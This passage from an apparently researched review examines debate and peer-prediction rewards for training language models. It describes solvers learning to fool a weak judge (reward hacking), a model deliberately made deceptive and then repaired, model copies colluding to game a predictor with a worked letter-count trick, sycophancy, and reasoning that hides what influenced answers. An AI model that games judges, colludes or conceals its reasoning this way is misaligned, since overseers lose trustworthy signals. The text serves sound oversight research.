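The last two differences are not statistically significant, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.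 Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies changed few verdicts. The critic could also agree with the solution, so this was not the strict contest that the theory describes.

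In all these experiments from 2025 and 2026, the models argued as instructed, without being rewarded or trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

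Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

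This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a good explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In similar experiments by another team that year, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

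### The same flaw under debate and peer prediction

The expert in the earlier example finds that one lemma in a proof divides by a quantity that can be zero. Peer prediction rewards her for this only if another reviewer has found the same flaw independently. In a debate, she can point to the lemma and give a value for which the quantity is zero, and the editor can check the division. A single dissenter can therefore win against any number of reviewers who missed the flaw, provided that the editor can follow the objection.

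Peer prediction has the advantage over debate when the judge can't check the disputed claim. Suppose a consultant reports that the repeat customers in a test market were mostly friends of the founder. She learned this by talking to them, and the firm can't repeat the conversations. Her opponent denies it, and the directors have to decide whom to believe. Peer prediction can reward her if a second consultant talked to the same customers, even though the firm can't check either report.

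A mistake that everyone shares is a problem for both peer prediction and debate. Peer prediction rewards reviewers who repeat the mistake. Debate protects dissenters only if they can show the judge the mistake, and an editor who believes the same false convention may reject a correct objection to it.

Collusion affects peer prediction and debate differently. Reviewers under peer prediction can all earn more by agreeing to judge every proof by its title. Nobody has to bribe anyone, and no reviewer gains by breaking the agreement. Debaters can't increase their joint income by colluding, because the prize is the same whoever wins. If a journal pays the winner $1,000, a critic who has found a decisive flaw gives up $1,000 by keeping quiet, so the author would have to pay him at least that much.

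But an author usually wants more than the prize. If publication is worth another $500 to her, she can offer the critic $1,200 to keep quiet and still come out $300 ahead. A larger prize doesn't prevent this, since it raises what she can offer and what he will demand by the same amount. The journal could pay the critic a separate bounty for each flaw, but then the author could plant flaws for him to find and split the money with him. The journal's best protection is probably a critic whom the author can't identify, or several critics, so that she would have to bribe each one.

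## Training language models on peer-prediction rewards

A consultant answers honestly under a payment rule because she expects to earn more that way. A language model can be trained with such a rule without expecting anything. It writes several answers to a question, the rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Peer prediction suits this process in one respect, because developers need rewards for questions whose answers they can't check. But the theorems describe what rational agents would do under a payment rule, and training may not lead to the same behaviour.

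### Scoring answers with a small predictor

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen use peer prediction both to evaluate and to train models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and another is the *target*. A separate model is the predictor. The source's score is

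ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

which is the same formula as GEM's. Participants take turns in both roles, and each one's scores as a source add up to its total. A target earns nothing, but no participant knows which role it has, so it has no reason to write worse answers as a target.

The predictor first reads three other questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how each tends to write. The prompt presents the participants as Alice and Bob, two students who answered without seeing each other's work. The predictor then reads the new question and Alice's answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each word of Bob's answer. For the second term, they repeat this without any of Alice's answers.

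Each answer includes the model's full reasoning and is typically several hundred words long. The final answer is a tiny part of that text, so the score depends mostly on how well one model's reasoning predicts another's.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first shows that, under a common prior and if the predictors are also rewarded by the log score, it is an equilibrium for all participants and predictors to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, as Kong and Schoenebeck's did.

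The second theorem drops the assumption of a common prior, which is hard to justify for models trained on different data. Each participant and each predictor may have its own prior, as long as all the priors are independent draws from the same population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if there are enough participants and predictors, because a lie that exploits one predictor's unusual beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

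The number required is

16(*I* + *L*)/ε × ln[(*I* + *L*)/ε + |*A*|/δ],

where *I* limits how much one answer can reveal about another, *L* limits how far two priors can differ, ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. Suppose *I* and *L* are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%. A multiple-choice question with four options then needs about 1,470 participants and as many predictors. For texts of up to 1,023 characters, the formula gives about 1.6 million, and *I* would be much larger than 1 for texts that long. The main experiments used four participants and one predictor, so their results have to stand without the second theorem.

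### Repairing a deceptive model

The training experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues first made it deceptive by training it on 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then tried to remove the deception without using any correct answers.

Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring one. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Grades from a model judge worked less well as a reward, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

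The result shows that a very weak model can produce a useful training signal. But the same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model that had not been made deceptive, so the experiment is only evidence that the method can repair a deceptive model. Three of the four copies were honest, so a score for resembling the majority might have worked just as well. The researchers also take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimisation, but this was a mild test. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones the predictor overrates.

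### Why smaller predictors sometimes did better

In the paper's experiments, small predictors were often better than large ones at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. The predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers more clearly as the participants became larger relative to the predictor, and still separated them when the participants were over 100 times larger. Model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

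Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant's honesty matters much more when the juror is weak and depends on the informant than when the juror is capable and can work out most of the case alone.

Suppose a strong predictor gives the target's conclusion a probability of 90% on its own, 95% after seeing an honest source and 85% after seeing a deceptive one. The two sources' scores differ by ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11. If a weak predictor starts at 25%, and the honest source would raise it to 60% and the deceptive one would lower it to 10%, the scores differ by ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79.

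This explanation requires a predictor that takes deceptive answers at face value. With exact probabilities, no source could have a negative score on average, because mutual information is never negative. If Alice always lies, an accurate predictor would treat her answers as evidence for the opposite. The advantage of small predictors therefore seems to come from taking false answers at face value, while the theorems assume that predictors are accurate.

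The pattern is also less regular than the paper's term for it, "inverse scaling", suggests. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the predictor, a model from the same family, had 0.5 billion parameters, on 44% when it had 3 billion, and on 74% when it had 7 billion.

Results were worse when the researchers asked whether the scores picked out correct answers. This table gives the correlation between the score of an answer and its correctness:

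| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest predictors, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. The researchers point out that correlations tend to be low when one of the variables is simply right or wrong. But that can't make a positive correlation negative. In this test, a developer with a 7-billion-parameter model would have done better to use it as a judge.

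The score tracks accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects, with a correlation of 0.50 between a model's mean score in a subject and its accuracy there. The correlation varied greatly by field, from 0.82 for biology and 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' priors differ less in the sciences. The score worked best in fields such as mathematics, where developers can often check answers by other means.

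They recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, given how much the results depend on the choice, but the predictor that does best on those questions may not do best on the ones the developer can't check.

### Collusion among models

Swapping the source and the target doesn't change the score if the probabilities are exact, since

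ln P(*t* | *s*) − ln P(*t*) = ln[P(*s*, *t*) / (P(*s*)P(*t*))] = ln P(*s* | *t*) − ln P(*s*).

In a group of two, an exact predictor would therefore give an honest participant and a liar the same score, apart from small effects of the examples in the prompt. This is consistent with the first theorem, which guarantees that a participant scores at least as high by being honest as it would by lying, but not that it scores higher than a liar in the same group.

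In larger groups, the score depends on how many others give similar answers. Suppose any two honest answers share 1 nat of information, as do any two deceptive ones, while an honest and a deceptive answer share 0.2. In a group of four with one deceiver, each honest participant gets 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the deceiver gets 0.6. With two deceivers, everyone gets 1.4. With three, the deceivers get 2.2 each and the honest participant gets 0.6.

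Qiu and colleagues found much the same when they varied the number of deceivers among four Llama models. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. When the researchers compared each participant's score with what it would have scored by switching between honesty and deception, honesty scored higher overall in every group with the smaller predictor.

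The deceivers in these tests had separate instructions and didn't coordinate. Copies of one model can coordinate without communicating, because they tend to react to a question in the same way. A large gap in ability between participants and predictor would make this easier. Suppose the participants can count the letters in a question but the predictor can't. If each participant ends its answer with the remainder after dividing that count by 97, the predictor can't guess the target's number on its own, but it can copy the number from the source's answer. This raises the score by up to ln 97 ≈ 4.6 nats without adding anything useful. Correct answers also earn their reward because the participants can work them out and the predictor can't.

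The theorems don't cover such tricks, because they apply only to participants that change their own answers without using anything else they have in common. Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. A developer could at least use participants from several model families, as the researchers did in separate tests. Small predictors still tended to do best in those tests, including against a model that ordinary training on human approval had made misleading. Mixing families would not rule out such tricks, though, because models from different families can all count letters.

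### The Bayesian Truth Serum against flattery

Mytsyk and colleagues use the Bayesian Truth Serum to train models not to give in to the user's opinion. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. One model writes 64 responses to the prompt, and these serve as the peers. Each response includes reasoning, an answer, and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The mechanism scores the responses against each other without being given the correct answer, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

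A model that always agrees with the user ignores its own conclusion. In the earlier example of reviewers whose impressions are right 80% of the time, an honest report had an expected information score of +0.126 and a lie had −0.434. If the user's opinion matches the respondent's own conclusion half the time, agreeing with the user has an expected score of (0.126 − 0.434)/2 = −0.154. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, on average over questions, agreeing with the user scores lower than answering honestly once the group is large enough.

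SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 800 questions and tested on 100 others. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included and fell by two percentage points when it was not.

To find out which part of the reward mattered, they trained the same model on other rewards. The table gives changes in percentage points, first for a prompt that asks only for an answer and then for one that also asks for a prediction:

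| Reward | Flipped answers, answer only | Accuracy under pressure, answer only | Flipped answers, with prediction | Accuracy under pressure, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | +13 | −18.5 | +20 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 | −24.0 | −25 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 | −20.9 | +20 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 | −24.0 | +22 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 | +0.5 | −5 |
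| Robust version with a fixed budget | +0.2 | −5 | −3.6 | +2 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 | −21.9 | +22 |

The full Truth Serum did about as well as a reward based on correct answers. When trained on the information score alone, the model learned to give nearly the same answer to every question. Under one prompt, its flips fell by 24 points, but only because a model that always gives the same answer can't be swayed.

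The results don't fit the theory well. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum failed to reduce flattery, though it is the only one of these mechanisms with a strict guarantee for groups of this size, while the Peer Truth Serum worked despite having the weakest guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the two successful mechanisms worked because both reward rarer answers more. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the robust version's rewards are much noisier because it scores each response against only two others. Neither idea explains why the prediction score worked by itself, since that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer.

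The main result comes from one training run and 100 test questions, and it didn't carry over well to other models. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 became significantly less prone to flipping its answers on these questions, and only under the prompt that asks for a prediction. In that run, the model ended up giving the same answer whatever the user said, so the researchers used an earlier version, which they picked by looking at the correct answers. One of the remaining models had little room to improve because it flipped only 10% of its answers before training. In a separate test with repeated pressure over five turns, all five models held their position for longer, three of them significantly.

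The method also needed about 80 times as much computation as ordinary training on labelled examples. The ordinary training reduced flips to 1%, so the peer-prediction method makes sense only where correct answers are scarce.

The experiment is limited as a way to reward explanations because the Truth Serum scored only the true-or-false answers and the predictions, not the reasoning. Mytsyk and colleagues report that responses often argued for one conclusion and then gave the opposite answer in the last line. Rewarding the last line can bring the argument and the answer back into agreement, but it does not directly reward better arguments.

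### Peer prediction without changing the models

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers multiple-choice questions, and three others, called discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant rule scores the labels in batches of eight questions. After each round, the procedure leaves the models themselves unchanged but adjusts the probabilities with which each discriminator gives its labels, raising the probability of labels that would have scored higher. After ten rounds, a majority vote decides which answers count as correct.

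The table compares the final vote with the best discriminator before the game and with the best of four other ways of combining the models' outputs:

| Questions | Best discriminator alone | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
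| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over the best single model range from 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, every method scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The three discriminators' accuracies were far apart at first but nearly equal by the end. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the weakest rose from 57% to 86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from weaker models coming to agree with the others, which raises accuracy when the others are right.

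Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' labels are independent given the truth, and justify this by running the models separately. But models run separately can still make correlated mistakes, as the measurements of correlated errors showed. The discriminators also judge only whether an answer is correct, so the game does not reward explanations.

### Does training lead to the honest equilibrium?

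Even when honesty is an equilibrium, training may not reach it. Training improves a model in small steps from wherever it starts, and it can stop at any point where no small step helps. All of these mechanisms also have uninformative equilibria, where training could stop.

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study two agents who learn from experience under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In each round, an agent can be honest, swap the labels, always write "good" or always write "bad". Economists often assume only that learners have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best single strategy would have done. They first prove that, for any mechanism that uses a fixed number of past rounds, some pair of no-regret learners never becomes honest. The two can follow a prearranged series of reports that ignores their signals, and neither would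 have done better with a fixed strategy.

The second result is positive but covers a narrower class of learners. These agents keep a running total of what each of the four strategies would have earned, and mostly choose the one with the highest total. With two labels and positively related signals, the agents eventually settle on either both being honest or both swapping.

The proof depends on the fact that an agent who always writes "good" keeps a total between −1 and 1, however many rounds she plays. She gains a point when her peer's current report is "good" and loses one when her peer's previous report was "good", so each "good" from her peer adds a point and then subtracts one a round later. With an honest peer and impressions that are right 80% of the time, an honest agent averages 0.18 points per round, or about 180 after 1,000 rounds. As one agent's total for honesty grows, she is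 honest more often, which increases the other's reward for honesty.

Swapping can build up in the same way. Agents that start with no preference have no more reason to end up honest than swapping. A language model doesn't start neutral, because its earlier training taught it to use "true" and "false" in the usual way. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their model won't learn to invert all its answers.

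Feng and colleagues added a condition to the theorem on how quickly the agents stop experimenting, after a reader found a gap in the original proof. Their simulations don't test the theorem, because the simulated signals break one of its assumptions. A language model is also very different from an agent with four running totals, because it has billions of parameters that affect all its answers at once and can write an unlimited number of texts.

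Agents can also drift away from honest reporting when they know more than they can report. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders whose impressions of an essay vary on a fine scale but who can write only "high" or "low". Suppose the average impression is 0, the teacher asks graders to write "high" for anything above 0.1, and each grader earns a point for agreeing with a peer. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that her peer's is above 0.1, so she writes "low". If other graders near the threshold do the same, it rises to, say, 0.13, and the graders just above it now have the same reason to write "low". This continues until everyone writes "low" for every essay.

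Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the drift usually stops at a line that still separates better essays from worse ones. But in many cases only one such line is stable, and the teacher can't choose where it falls. Frongillo and colleagues found similar limits for the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. They suggest asking for more detailed reports and then converting them to "high" or "low", which gives the teacher a larger choice of stable lines. A model that must answer "true" or "false" is in a similar position to these graders, since its confidence can take many values. Training could therefore change how confident the model must be before it answers "true".

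The language-model papers don't show that training will generally reach an honest equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that their discriminators converge to honesty, but they assume that the discriminators start close to honesty and that the procedure keeps them there. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that training reduces flattery, only that flattery earns less on average. They also show that training can get stuck. If all 64 responses in a group give the same answer and confidently predict it, each scores zero, and the model doesn't change because training responds only to differences within the group.

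### Is the rewarded reasoning faithful?

Peer prediction could in principle reward a model's reasoning as well as its answer, as Qiu and colleagues' score does. But that reward depends on whether the text helps to predict what peers write. Suppose two models recognise a familiar problem, recall the answer and then write out the textbook derivation. Each derivation predicts the other well, so both models score highly, although neither used the derivation to find the answer. None of the three studies of peer rewards measured faithfulness, so the best available evidence on faithfulness comes from models trained on correct answers.

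Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded them only for correct answers. They measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training:

- *Causal importance*: they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If its answer was already settled near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning made little difference.
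- *Sufficiency*: they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the text to a second model, with and without the original question. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was enough by itself.

For the main 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and sufficiency fell on 17, even though training generally made the model more accurate. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave about the same accuracy. On the other puzzles, accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher with reasoning. The model had apparently learned to solve some of the puzzles directly and kept writing reasoning because the format required it.

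Both problems were fairly easy to fix. On eight puzzles where causal importance and sufficiency had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model. After the usual training on correct answers, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures without reducing accuracy.

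Causal importance would be the more useful addition to a peer-prediction reward when the judge has no correct answers, because calculating it requires only the model's own answers. A model might learn to inflate causal importance by writing filler and giving its answer only at the end, but sufficiency also rose in these experiments, and filler wouldn't raise it.

A model's reasoning can influence its answer and still leave out something that influenced it more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested for this by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Among 12 models with downloadable weights, the share of these cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found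 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. How a model was trained seemed to affect the rate more than its size did.

Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5% of the time) or to the user's opinion (53.9%). The second figure is relevant to the Truth Serum experiment. A model that gives in to users less often has less to acknowledge, but it may be no more likely to acknowledge giving in when it still does.

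These percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

Which text the judge reads also matters. In a simple keyword search, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Peer scores don't encourage a model to close this gap. If a hint appears in only one model's prompt, mentioning it doesn't help predict what the others write, and the model would score higher by using the space for arguments its peers are likely to make too.
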